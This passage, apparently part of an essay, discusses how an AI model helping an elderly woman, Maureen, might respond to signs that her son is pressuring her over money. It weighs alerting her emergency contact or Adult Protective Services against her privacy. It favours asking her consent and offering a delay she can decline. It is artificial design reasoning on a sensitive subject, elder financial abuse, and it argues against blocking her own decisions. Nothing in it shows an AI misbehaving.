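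Alerting someone else is the most dangerous response, because the obvious person to alert may be the one applying the pressure. Maureen's emergency contact is likely to be Paul. If he is threatening her, a message to him reveals that she has confided in the assistant, and he could take the tablet away. If he isn't, the message exposes her private decisions and may start a family quarrel over a false alarm. An automatic report to Adult Protective Services would avoid warning Paul, but the agency would have to investigate 98 mistaken reports to find 16 real cases.

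Maureen could reduce this danger by naming a contact in advance for worries about money, preferably someone who neither handles her money nor expects to inherit it. The assistant should still ask her before it sends that person anything. An exception is reasonable if she describes an immediate threat to her life or safety and can't answer, but unusual wording and a Friday deadline are far from enough to justify one.

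A warning sign alone shouldn't stop the transaction, since most of the people it would stop are making their own decisions. The assistant can offer Maureen a delay, which she can decline. If she replies that she doesn't want to sign but can't say no to her son, the assistant doesn't need to estimate the probability of undue influence, because she has told it what she wants. It should leave the form unsent and offer to help her arrange a private appointment at the bank.
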